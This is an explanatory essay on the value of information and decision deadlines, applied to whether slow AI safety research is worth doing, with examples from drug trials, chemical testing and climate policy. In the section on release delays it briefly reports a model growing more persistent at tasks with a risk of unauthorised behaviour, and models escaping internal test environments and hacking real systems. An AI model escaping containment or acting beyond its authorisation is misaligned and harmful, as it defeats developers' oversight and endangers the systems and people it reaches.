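# Why information that arrives after key AI decisions loses its value

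## Why is information worth nothing once the choice is made?

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing the information instead of before. People use it to work out whether a medical trial or a weather forecast is worth its price. A report that would not change any action has no value in this sense, and a report that arrives after the action is too late to change it, however accurate it is.

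Companies and governments may make their most important choices about AI within a few years, and some AI safety research takes longer than that. Whether the slower research is still worth doing depends on how information gets its value, when the choices are made, and whether anyone can undo them.

### Perfect and imperfect information

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) credits the first definition of the value of information to a 1966 paper by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. Howard's example was a construction company bidding for a government contract. Each firm submits a sealed price, the lowest price wins, and the company does not know its rivals' bids. Howard worked out what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. Knowing this, the company would bid just under it, or stay out if it was below the company's own costs. A risk-neutral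 company should pay at most its expected profit with the information minus its expected profit without it. Once the company has submitted its bid, the information is worth nothing to that bid because the company can no longer use it to change the price.

To put this generally, suppose a decision-maker picks an act $a$, the world is in some state $s$ with probability $P(s)$, and the outcome has utility $u(a,s)$, a number for how good it is. Without further information the best she can expect is

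$$V_0=\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

If she will learn the state before choosing, she can pick the best act for each state, and she can expect

$$V_{\text{perfect}}=\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a u(a,s).$$

The value of perfect information is $V_{\text{perfect}}-V_0$. The formulas for these two terms contain the same numbers and differ only in whether the choice is made before or after the facts are known. Operations researchers call the problem of choosing afterwards the "wait-and-see" problem. *Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) uses this term and describes the value of perfect information as the gap between that problem and one in which some decisions have to be made first.

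Real evidence seldom settles the state. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked on this harder case in a book of 1961, which Wiley later reissued. The aim of Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000), was to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for the economics of sampling, where someone has to decide how much data to buy. If a study can give various results $x$, the decision-maker can expect

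$$V_{\text{imperfect}}=\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid x)\,u(a,s),$$

where $P(s\mid x)$ is her probability for the state after seeing the result. The value of the study is $V_{\text{imperfect}}-V_0$, and it can never exceed the value of perfect information.

Suppose a company has built an AI model and can either release it or hold it back. The company puts the probability that the model is safe at 0.8.

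| | Model is safe (0.8) | Model is not safe (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without more information, the company should release, for an expected value of 2. Suppose a perfectly reliable safety report arrives first. Four times in five the news is good and the company releases, for +10. Otherwise the company holds back and gets 0. The expected value is now 8, so the report is worth 6. All of that 6 comes from the bad news, which one time in five prevents a release that would have lost 30. The good news adds nothing, because the company would have released anyway.

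A less reliable test is worth less. Suppose a test gives the right verdict nine times in ten, whether or not the model is safe. A pass raises the probability of safety to about 0.97 and a fail lowers it to about 0.31, so the company releases after a pass and holds back after a fail. That makes the situation worth 6.6 and the test worth 4.6. With six right verdicts in ten, the test is worth only 0.4. With fifty-five in a hundred, it is worth nothing, even though it still provides some evidence. Release is the better choice as long as the probability of safety is above 0.75, and a fail on this test lowers it only to about 0.77, so the company would release whatever the result.

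Finally, if the perfect report arrives after an irreversible release, the company expects 2 with or without it. In the one case in five where the news is bad, the company learns that it will lose 30 but can't prevent the loss. The report is worth 0 because, as with the weak test, no result would change what the company does. Unlike the weak test, the report can't be made useful by improving its accuracy.

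The moment after which new information can no longer change a given choice at acceptable cost is that choice's decision deadline, and information that arrives after it is late information. (If the company could recall the model cheaply, the release would be a revisable decision and the deadline would fall later.)

The deadline for useful information can also pass before anyone formally approves a decision. Information has no value once a manager's mind is made up, according to O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, an extract from a textbook on decision analysis. If a company's executives will release a model whatever the report on it contains, the report is already too late, even before the release.

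*The Value of Information* (Macauley, 2005), a paper written for NASA on the worth of satellite data, lists the circumstances in which information has no value: the decision-maker already feels certain, a wrong decision would have no bad consequences, or she can take no action in response to the information. Information that arrives after the choice is made falls under the last of these. Macauley uses the same condition to explain why better forecasts of severe weather would do little for many people in developing countries, who have few ways to act on them.

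She also gives the example of a farmer who can harvest his whole crop today for a sure 40,000 dollars, or spread the work over two days and earn 45,000 if the weather holds but 22,500 if heavy rain comes. A forecast is worth most to him, nearly 3,900 dollars, when he is indifferent between the two plans. It is worth nothing if he is already sure whether it will rain, even if he is wrong. Once he has cut the whole field, he can learn from tomorrow's weather whether he chose well, but he can no longer change his decision.

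### Why later knowledge drops out

The release example rests on the rule that a choice can depend only on what the chooser knows when making it. Engineers who plan sequences of decisions include this rule as a constraint. *Multi-timescale Stochastic Programming with Applications in Power Systems* (2025) calls it non-anticipativity, meaning that a decision at stage $t$ may vary only with what was revealed before $t$. If two possible futures look identical up to that stage, the plan must prescribe the same act in both, even when one of them ends badly.

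Everitt and colleagues, who study what AI systems have incentives to do, represent the rule in a diagram. Arrows run into each decision from the facts the agent can observe at that point, and the agent's policy maps those observations to an act. A further fact has value if adding an arrow from it to the decision raises the best attainable utility. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) describes the same operation with two diagrams, one of which has the decision-maker learn a certain variable before the first decision. The value of information is the difference in worth between the two. A fact that arrives after a decision has no arrow into that decision, so the policy cannot use the fact to choose an act.

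The arithmetic agrees. Once the company has irrevocably released, only one act, $r$, is left, and averaging over all the results a later study might bring gives back the original expectation:

$$\sum_x P(x)\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,u(r,s)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(r,s).$$

The study will change the company's beliefs, possibly by a lot. But on average the changes cancel out, and the company has no choice left for them to affect.

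These diagrams also limit how much faster research could help. Everitt and colleagues define the value of information only for facts that do not depend on the decision, because nobody can observe a decision's consequences before making it. A hidden flaw in a model is such a fact, and a quicker study could reveal one before release. The public's actual use of the model can be observed only after release. Good forecasts of that use may exist beforehand, but the observations can inform only a later decision, or a later stage of the same release if the company releases the model in stages.

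### Good's theorem

The best-known result about the value of information is the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem Good was solving to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good's answer was that the better-informed agent can expect to choose better. Torsell shows that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had proved a version in a note he never published.

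The proof is short. For each act $a$ and each possible result $x$, let

$$f(a,x)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(x\mid s)\,u(a,s),$$

which is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from the cases where the study gives result $x$. An agent who chooses without looking must take one act across all results and gets $\max_a\sum_x f(a,x)$. An agent who looks first can take the best act for each result and gets $\sum_x\max_a f(a,x)$. The second quantity is at least as large, because for every single result the best act does at least as well as whichever act the uninformed agent settled on. It is strictly larger unless some one act is best whatever the result.

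In the release example with the nine-in-ten test, releasing contributes 6.6 in the cases where the model passes and −4.6 where it fails, while holding back contributes 0 in both. A company that doesn't know the test result must make the same choice in both cases, so the most it can get is 2, by releasing. A company that knows the result can release only if the model passes, which raises the total to 6.6.

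In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow draw a comparison with taxes. A government that is free to set a different tax regime in each American state can do at least as well, by its own measure of total income, as one that must set a single regime for the whole country.

All of this assumes that there is still a choice to make. If only one act is available, taking the maximum over acts has no effect and the two quantities are equal. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms says that the acts available after the experiment must be equivalent, in their consequences, to the acts available before it. He illustrates a failure of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The test gave him good information but used up the match.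 A study that runs past a deadline also loses the options it was meant to inform, though more slowly, because they expire while the researchers work.

Ahmed and Salow take "free" to mean that getting the information requires no money, no time and no missed opportunities, so the theorem doesn't imply that a company should postpone a release until a study is finished. That depends on whether the answer is worth more than the company would lose by waiting. In the example, a company that would lose more than 6 by waiting for the perfect report should release without it.

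The theorem guarantees a gain only in expectation, so an accurate report can still leave someone worse off. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) describes someone deciding whether to go out when sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. She stays in if she learns nothing more about the weather. If she is told truthfully that it is not raining, she goes out, and on a windy day she gets 6 instead of 8.

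In some disputed cases, looking is also a bad idea even in expectation. Wheeler describes the lore that all such exceptions hide some cost of learning, but Ahmed and Salow disagree, and their main case has no obvious hidden cost. In it, a person glances at an unmarked clock with sixty positions. Her glance only narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones, of which the middle is the true one. If the true position is odd, two of the three candidates are even, so her evidence favours even, and vice versa. If she intends to bet on odd or even after looking, she can foresee that she will bet on the wrong one. Good's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the possible observations are mutually exclusive, and these overlap. Whether perception works like this is open to argument, and Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle it.

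These disputes are about what an agent will do with evidence when she has several acts to choose from, so they hardly affect the case of late information. An agent with only one act left will perform it whatever she learns and however she reasons, so the outcome stays the same. In this respect, the claim that information is worth nothing once the choice is made is safer than the theorem that free information never hurts.

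### What the result leaves standing

The report's value is zero only for a particular decision by a particular decision-maker. Pettigrew defines the value of gathering evidence relative to a decision that the agent will face, so a different decision gives a different value. Suppose a second company has a model of the same design, with the same odds and payoffs, and has not yet released it. The report that came too late for the first company is worth the full 6 to the second. The first company can also use the report when deciding whether to release its next model, if that model shares the old one's weaknesses. The report's value for that decision depends on how much the two models have in common.

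Accountability is a less straightforward case. An inquiry after a harmful release can establish who knew what, in time for a court or regulator to use the findings when choosing whether to award compensation or impose a penalty. The prospect of an inquiry may also make executives more careful before the release. That benefit comes from their expecting an investigation, even if they cannot guess what it would find. It gives a society a reason to build a reputation for investigating, even when the findings come too late to help the people already harmed.

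Some knowledge may be worth having whether or not anyone acts on it. Pettigrew presents a counterpart of Good's theorem, due to the philosopher Graham Oddie, in which the goal is to maximise the accuracy of one's beliefs. It shows that gathering evidence never lowers expected accuracy and often raises it. The result doesn't involve a practical decision, so a deadline cannot affect it. By this measure, a historian's account written ten years after a release is worth as much as a warning the day before.

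### The deadline argument

AI timelines are probability distributions over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. One level people often ask about is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Frontier AI companies build the most capable models of their time, and currently include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their choices include how to train a model and whether to release it. Legislatures choose what to require of these companies, and funders choose which safety research to pay for.

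The deadline argument holds that short timelines make slow research on AI a poor investment. Its premises are these:

1. Research on AI has value only through the choices it changes.
2. The choices that matter most for how AI turns out will fall within the next few years.
3. Slow research will reach the people who make those choices only after they have chosen.
4. Nobody will be able to reopen those choices at an acceptable cost.

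From these it concludes that slow research is worth little, and that people who could do faster work should do that instead.

Decision theory supports only the first of the four premises, and only if we set aside the value of knowledge for its own sake, which seems fair when the purpose of the research is to prevent harm. The second premise is a forecast, and it does not follow from short timelines alone, because the decisive choices could come well before transformative AI or some time after it. The third concerns the sum of two delays. The reporting lag runs from the start of the research to a usable result, and the uptake lag runs from that result to a change in what a company, government or funder does. If a study takes two years and officials take another three to act on it, the total delay is five years.

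Even if all four premises are true, they show only that slow research is worth nothing to the most important choices, and other choices will remain. Suppose a perfect but slow report misses the release decision above but arrives in time for a later one with a tenth of the stakes. The report is then worth 0.6, while the quick test that was right six times in ten, delivered before the original release, was worth 0.4. The slow report can still be more valuable, so the conclusion depends on how much the early choices outweigh the later ones, as well as on their coming first.

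The argument also requires the same choices to be both imminent and irreversible, because only then would slow research come too late to help. A company may have to make a decision next month that it can reverse the month after, and an irreversible decision may be ten years away.

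## How much value does a delay remove when the deadline is uncertain?

A researcher starting a study seldom knows when the company or legislature she hopes to inform will decide. She can still work out how much value a delay would remove if she can estimate how likely the decision is to still be open at each future date.

Suppose her study is worth $V$ if it arrives in time and nothing if it arrives late. Let $L$ be the total lag, meaning the reporting lag plus the uptake lag, and let $S(L)$ be the probability that the choice is still open after that time. The study brings $V$ with probability $S(L)$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is

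$$V\times S(L).$$

Breese and Horvitz (2013), in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, derive a product of the same kind for a program that must finish a calculation by a known deadline but has an uncertain running time. The researcher may know roughly how long her study will take but not when the decision will be made. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* calls this kind of deadline stochastic. The arithmetic is the same in both cases because only the chance of finishing before the deadline matters.

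### A quick study against a better one

The simplest assumption about the deadline is a constant hazard: as long as the choice is open, the chance that it closes in the next day is the same every day. If the hazard is $h$ per year, then

$$S(L)=e^{-hL}.$$

At a hazard of 0.25 per year, an open choice has a 22 per cent chance of closing within a year and stays open for four years on average. This rate is an illustration, not an estimate of when any AI decision will fall. A quick study worth 6 that takes six months, including uptake, keeps an expected value of $6e^{-0.125}$, or about 5.3. A better study worth 10 that takes three years, including uptake, keeps $10e^{-0.75}$, or about 4.7. The quick study is therefore worth more at this hazard, but the better study is worth more when the hazard is below about 0.20.

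| Yearly hazard | Average wait | Quick study | Better study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.50 | 2 years | 4.7 | 2.2 |

The two studies are level at the hazard

$$h^*=\frac{\ln(10/6)}{3-0.5}\approx 0.20,$$

which means an average wait of about five years. Only the difference between the two lags enters this formula. If officials took a further year to act on either study, both would lose another 22 per cent of their value and the break-even hazard would stay the same.

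The value a delay removes depends on the spread of possible deadlines as well as their average. At a hazard of 0.25 per year, the average deadline is four years away. The better study reports after three years and still loses more than half its value, because half of all such choices close within 2.8 years. If the deadline were known to be exactly four years away, both studies would arrive in time, and the better one would be worth 10, compared with 6 for the other.

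Uncertainty about the hazard also favors the slower study. Suppose hazards of 0.05 and 0.45 are equally likely, so the average is still 0.25. The quick study is again worth about 5.3, but the slower, better one is now worth 5.6, because the chance of a late deadline adds more to its value than the chance of an early one removes. Using a single average hazard in the formula therefore undervalues slow research.

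### Uncertain lags and several choices

Researchers rarely know exactly how long a study will take, either. The study's expected value is then $V$ times the average of $S(L)$ over the possible lags. If the better study is equally likely to take one year or five, its average lag is still three years, but at a hazard of 0.25 its expected value rises from 4.7 to 5.3, the same as the quick study's.

In *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems*, Whitmeyer and Williams (2024) prove more generally that someone who gives less weight to later periods does at least as well with an uncertain arrival date as with a certain one that has the same average, whatever the information is. The weights can represent the probability that the choice falls in each period, which shrinks over time under a constant hazard. It doesn't shrink this way when the choice has a scheduled date,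 so an uncertain arrival date can then be worse. If the choice falls exactly four years from now, a study that takes exactly three years is worth 10, while one that is equally likely to take one year or five is worth only 5.

A study that bears on several choices has an expected value of

$$\sum_i V_i\,S_i(L),$$

with a separate value and survival probability for each choice. Suppose the two studies also bear on a second choice with half the stakes, worth 3 to the quick study and 5 to the better one, and that this choice has a hazard of only 0.05. The quick study's total is 8.2 and the better study's is 9.0, so a smaller choice that stays open longer is enough to reverse the ranking.

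Adding up the values like this assumes that the payoff from each choice doesn't depend on the other choices. Under the same assumption, Whitmeyer and Williams show that one arrival schedule for a piece of information is at least as good as another in every decision problem only if, at every date, the information is at least as likely to have arrived. The sum would be misleading if, for example, releasing one model let rivals copy it and that changed what the company could gain by holding back the next.

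### Information that arrives in time but out of date

Unlike late information, stale information arrives in time for the decision, but it describes a situation that has since changed. For example, a company might use tests of last year's model to decide whether to release this year's.

Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Latency*, work out how uncertainty grows with the age of the last observation. Their decision-maker sees some changing quantity exactly, but with a delay $\tau$, and she knows the statistical law by which it changes. For short delays the variance of her forecast error is about $\sigma^2\tau$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how fast the quantity moves, so an observation twice as old leaves twice the variance. If the quantity tends to return to a long-run average at rate $\kappa$, the variance is

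$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\kappa}\left(1-e^{-2\kappa\tau}\right).$$

The variance levels off at $\sigma^2/2\kappa$, because when an observation is very old, she can rely only on the long-run average. If the quantity does not revert to an average, the variance grows without limit.

How much value a delay removes depends on how the loss from an error grows with its size. In *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026) find that if the loss grows with the square of the error, a complete observation of age $\tau$ keeps a fraction $e^{-2\tau/T}$ of its value, where $T$ is the time scale on which the situation changes. The observation loses half its value after about $0.35T$. In their simplest example, the task is to estimate the average of two independent sensors. One current reading is worth half as much as two current readings, so it is worth more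 than two readings that are both older than about $0.35T$.

An early study can lose more value by going stale than a late one. Suppose again that the choice falls exactly four years from now, that each study takes its readings just before it reports, and that $T$ is five years. By the time of the choice, the quick study's readings are three and a half years old and the study is worth 1.5, while the better study's readings are one year old and that study is worth 6.7. The researchers could recover the quick study's full value of 6 by repeating it just before the choice, but they could not restore the value of a study that reported after the choice. Other findings, such as a mathematical proof about a training method, may hardly go stale.

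The value lost to a delay may also depend on how far AI capability advances rather than on how much time passes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a model of AI development in which safety knowledge can lose value as capability advances and keep it while capability stands still. A finding might then lose less value over two years of slow progress than over six months of fast progress.

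For a single decision-maker choosing on a given date, fresher information is never worse in expectation. Subedi and Shrestha's argument resembles Good's, because the more recent record contains everything in the older one. But she will not necessarily be more certain after every observation. A lender who has just seen a borrower miss a payment knows that the borrower is in trouble. Some months after that report, recovery and continued trouble are both plausible, so the lender is less certain. Later still, the old report hardly matters, and the lender can assume that this borrower, like most, is probably paying.

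The regularity of reports also affects how old the latest one is when someone needs it. If reports come every thirty days, the latest is fifteen days old on average, but if they come just as often at random times, it is thirty days old, because a randomly timed decision is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. A regulator who relies on AI companies' safety reports could likewise have older information if those reports come irregularly.

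With two parties, fresher information can do harm. Subedi and Shrestha show that when an insurer may drop customers as soon as their health worsens, delaying the insurer's information can leave customers better off. But a rule that lets the insurer see current information and forbids it to drop customers is at least as good as the delay.

The guarantee also fails if getting another observation means deciding later. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (Shaiderman and Solan, 2026) describes a navy that tracks a submarine for some days and then has to guess where it is. Each extra day brings another observation, but the submarine also moves again. If its starting position is unusually predictable, waiting can make the final guess worse. In one example with two possible positions, an immediate guess is right two times in three, and each further day of searching lowers the best achievable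 chance of being right. A company that postpones a release to run one more test could face the same problem if its knowledge of rivals or attackers goes out of date in the meantime.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

Multiplying $V$ by $S(L)$ assumes that a study's value doesn't depend on how soon the choice closes. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its example, a company interviews a job applicant who may accept another offer at any time, and strong applicants take other offers sooner than weak ones. The company therefore has the least time to learn about the applicants it would gain most from hiring.

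Safety research could face the same pattern if fast AI progress both hurries decisions and makes them more dangerous. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.05, as before, and the better study is worth 18 in the fast case and 2 in the slow one, its average value is still 10. After three years, however, it keeps only 3.2 of that, compared with 5.6 when value and hazard are independent. If it is instead worth 2 in the fast case and 18 in the slow one, it keeps 8.0. The correlation can therefore matter more than the difference in quality between the two studies, and researchers will often have to guess even whether it is positive or negative.

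The formula also assumes that a study loses all its value if it is late. But a company that has released a model may still be able to restrict it, in which case a late study keeps some of its value. The example is very sensitive to how much it keeps. At a hazard of 0.25, the two studies are worth the same if late results keep just one eighth of their value, and the better study is worth more if they keep more than that.

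Value may also drain away while the choice is still open. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) gives a measure for this, the expected cost of delayed action. If acts $a$ have utility $u(a,s,t)$ when someone takes them at time $t$, the cost of waiting from now, $t_0$, until $t$ is

$$\max_a\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s,t_0)-\max_a\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s,t).$$

The formula uses the same probabilities in both terms, so it measures only the value lost by waiting and leaves out anything learned in the meantime. Evidence from actual cases is needed to show how large such losses have been.

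Publishing partial results can reduce the loss from delay. Breese and Horvitz favour what they call flexible methods, which always keep the best answer found so far ready for use. Suppose the better study publishes an interim finding worth 4 after one year and the remaining 6 after three. At a hazard of 0.25, it is then worth $4e^{-0.25}+6e^{-0.75}$, or about 5.9, compared with 4.7 if it publishes everything after three years. That is also more than the quick study is worth.

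Interim results are especially useful if the researchers get some notice of the deadline. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* calls a signal that a deadline is near a "herald". An agent that responds to the signal at once meets the deadline, while one that keeps thinking may improve its answer but risks missing it. An announced release date could be such a signal for a research team with interim results ready to hand over.

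### Warnings that postpone the choice

In all the examples so far, the research does not affect the deadline. In September 2026, however, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its own researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

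Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company had recently paused the general release of new models after finding that its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not good enough. CyberScoop describes a six-week delay to a release, whereas a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to the pre-training of the next model, the first and largest stage of building it.

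In both cases, a finding that arrived before the deadline postponed the deadline. Such a warning also helps slower research. Suppose nobody can make the choice during a pause and the old hazard returns afterwards. A one-year pause within the better study's three years then raises that study's value from 4.7 to 6.1, and part of that gain is due to the warning. A six-week pause raises it only to 4.9, so delays as short as Anthropic's do little for research that takes years. Both warnings also came from inside the companies, where researchers don't have to wait for anyone to notice their work. Outsiders may find it harder to stop a release.

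A reassuring result can bring the decision forward. If a company releases its model as soon as a quick test finds nothing wrong, a slower study that would have found a deeper flaw arrives too late to affect the release.

Governments could set rules that adjust the deadline in response to research. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a dangerous and irreversible technology that people learn about both by waiting and by going ahead, and it recommends limits on the pace of development that change with what they learn. The paper also argues that the 2023 calls to pause large AI experiments now look premature, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. CyberScoop reports that in the summer after the paper appeared, models from several companies escaped their internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems.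 These incidents weaken the claim about harm. They also support the claim that some lessons come only from building the systems, in which case a pause delays those lessons as well as the decision.

Waiting can also be dangerous, because existing models stay in use. Gan estimates this effect over a hypothetical eighteen months of AI progress, using the AI Futures Project's guess that going at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A month's pause reduces later risk by giving safety researchers time to learn, but adds the risk of running the current model for another month. At the start of the period, the reduction is far larger than the added risk. By about month sixteen, the current model is so dangerous, and so little development remains to be made safer, that another month's pause does more harm than good.

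## What have studies of delayed information measured?

Most published estimates of the losses from delay come from models. Researchers in medicine, chemical safety and climate policy have calculated, often from invented or rough inputs, what a decision-maker would gain by waiting for better evidence and lose in the meantime. One experiment has also measured the effect of delay on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks step by step. The experimenters withheld part of the agents' instructions, supplied it at different points in the task and recorded how often the agents succeeded.

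### Patients treated before a trial reports

A drug trial's result can help only patients who are treated after it is reported. Health economists used to value a trial by multiplying the gain per patient by the number of eligible patients over the period in which the choice of drug mattered, excluding those who took part in the trial. Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient*, showed that this counts too many people, because it includes patients treated outside the trial during recruitment, follow-up and analysis, before the result is available. Subtracting these patients lowers the estimated value of any trial. It also favours smaller trials, because larger ones usually take longer to recruit, so more patients are treated before the result is reported.

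*Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (Krebs, Bubela and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example with hypothetical numbers. A regulator has to decide whether to approve a promising drug now or wait for another trial. Each year 500 people need treatment. The standard treatment cures an estimated 55 per cent of them and the new drug an estimated 65 per cent, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the standard treatment may be better. A cure is worth ten years of good health. Half of the trial's 200 patients get the new drug, and the results arrive after two years.

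Krebs and colleagues estimate that the extra evidence would save each later patient 0.087 years of health on average, by making the wrong choice of treatment less likely. This figure is rough because it comes from only ten random draws of the two cure rates. Over ten years the evidence would help 5,000 patients, for a total gain of 435.5 years. Waiting for the evidence means that 400 patients in the first year and 500 in the second get the standard treatment instead of the new drug. Krebs and colleagues put these patients' loss at 127.4 years, which leaves a net gain of 308.1 years, so the regulator should wait.

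In this calculation, the drug's ten useful years start when the trial reports. They may instead start today, for example if a better drug will replace this one at about the same date whether or not the regulator waits. Two of the ten years would then pass before the result arrives, so it would help only 4,000 patients. The gain would fall to about 348 years and the net gain to about 221. Each year of waiting reduces the gain by about 44 years, not counting any harm to the people who wait.

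Waiting still looks better, but that depends on how one counts the loss. Krebs and colleagues count a loss of a tenth of a year of health for each patient on the standard treatment, for each year until the trial reports. This is roughly right if patients whose treatment failed can take the new drug later. If patients have only one chance of a cure, each of the 900 loses a tenth of ten years, which is one year, or about 0.88 years after discounting. The total loss is then around 790 years of health, far more than the gain from waiting, and the regulator should approve the drug at once.

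Whether a regulator should wait for more research can also depend on her attitude to risk. In a second example, the cure rates are 34 per cent for the standard treatment and 39 per cent for a very uncertain new one. If a year of health counts the same whichever treatment produced it, research gains 527 years and delay loses 64. But Krebs and colleagues also consider a regulator who is willing to gamble because existing treatments are poor, and who gives extra weight to health gained from the riskier drug. With that weighting, research gains 80 and delay loses 254.5, so she approves the drug without waiting.

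Both examples assume that the trial will report on time. Hall, Edlin and colleagues (2012), in *Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information*, treat the reporting date as uncertain. They simulate a trial of a breast cancer drug in 2,000 patients, which can report only after 388 of them have relapsed or died. If the drug works well, relapses and deaths are rarer, so favourable results tend to arrive later than unfavourable ones. The trial may not report within the drug's useful life. Its value is then negative, because some patients received the worse treatment and the results came too late to use.

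A regulator who approves a drug at once can still run a trial and withdraw the drug if the results are bad. Eckermann and Willan (2007) show that the trial is worth less if reversing the approval is expensive, even if the regulator always makes the best decision available. A moderate reversal cost therefore removes only some of the value of late information.

### A quick chemical test against a slow one

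Delaying a decision on a new drug keeps a treatment from patients, while delaying one on a chemical already in use prolongs people's exposure. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) models the second case for a hypothetical chemical that reaches 350 million people. A regulator can order one of two tests. The quick test takes a year, costs 5,000 dollars and narrows the possible toxicity to a range of about 10,000-fold. The slow test takes five years, costs 5 million dollars and narrows it to about 100-fold. Restrictions take another two years to come into force, and the model covers twenty years of costs and benefits.

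Hagiwara and colleagues consider two kinds of regulator. One kind, the target-risk regulator, has a fixed limit for acceptable risk and restricts the chemical only when the evidence puts the risk above that limit with about 95 per cent confidence. The table shows what each test is worth to this regulator, in billions of dollars, if the chemical can kill.

| Uncertainty before testing | Quick test, no delay | Slow test, no delay | Quick test, with delay | Slow test, with delay |
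|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 10-million-fold | 31.4 | 36.7 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| Toxicity, 100,000-fold | 0.18 | 2.26 | 0.17 | 1.42 |
| Toxicity, 100,000-fold, and exposure | 0.02 | 9.89 | 0.02 | 6.23 |

When the toxicity is most uncertain, the slow test would be worth more than the faster one if both results came immediately, but the delay makes it worth less. In the other two cases, the slow test is worth far more even after the delay. The same is true of both cases when the harm is a temporary breathing problem, valued at 50 dollars in the model.

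In all three rows, delay removes about 8 per cent of the quick test's value and about 37 per cent of the slow test's. This regulator does nothing until she has a result, so each test loses the value of the years before its result arrives. After these losses, the quick test is worth more whenever its value without delay is at least about 69 per cent of the slow test's. The figure is 86 per cent in the top row and far below 69 per cent in the other two.

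The quick test falls short because its result hardly ever meets the regulator's standard of proof. In the middle row, it leads to restrictions in 0.1 per cent of cases, compared with 9.6 per cent for the slow test, even though its result arrives four years earlier. It is much like the weak safety test that could not change a company's decision to release its model.

The other kind of regulator, whom Hagiwara and colleagues call a benefit-risk decision-maker, weighs the cost of restrictions against the harm they prevent and can act on whatever evidence she has. In the case with the widest uncertainty about a deadly chemical, delay lowers the value of the quick test to her from $9.8 billion to $7.0 billion, and that of the slow test from $11.3 billion to minus $2.3 billion. The slow test's value turns negative because she would cut exposure by 73 per cent immediately if there were no test,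 and in the model she forgoes that cut while she waits. Even perfect knowledge of the toxicity is worth about minus $2 billion to her if it takes five years to arrive.

These losses come from postponing the restrictions, so she could avoid them by restricting the chemical now and revising the rules when the slow test's results arrive. She also loses less by waiting when the toxicity is initially less uncertain, because she would then cut exposure by only 24 per cent without a test. In that case, if the chemical can kill, the slow test is worth slightly more to her than the quick one, at 0.70 billion against 0.65 billion.

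Getting a result about five years sooner can make up for a large loss of precision. In one comparison for the target-risk regulator, a five-year test that removes 70% of the uncertainty about toxicity is worth $31.1 billion, while an almost immediate test that removes 40% is worth $31.4 billion.

Hagiwara and colleagues generally favour quick tests, partly because one slow test costs as much as a thousand quick ones. In the middle row of the table, the quick test is worth much less per chemical but returns over a hundred times as much per dollar. This matters to an agency that has tens of thousands of untested chemicals to spend the savings on, but it wouldn't matter to a regulator with a single important decision.

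### What a decade costs in climate policy

Climate economists have estimated the value of learning sooner how strongly greenhouse gases warm the planet. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) reports results from a model by Chris Hope. He valued halving the uncertainty at 10.3 trillion dollars if the knowledge came in time to adjust emissions by 2020, and at 9.7 trillion if it came in time for 2030. The ten-year delay therefore reduced the value by 600 billion dollars, or about 6 per cent. Hope adds that the knowledge has this value only if governments adjust their emissions in response.

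*Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger loss from delaying a better system of climate satellites. The model assumes that the world cuts emissions once measurements show, with 95 per cent confidence, that warming exceeds 0.2 degrees per decade. More accurate satellites would show this sooner. With future costs discounted at 3 per cent a year, the system is worth 11.67 trillion dollars if it launches in 2020 and 9.16 trillion if it launches in 2030, a loss of just over a fifth. At 5 per cent, the loss is two fifths.

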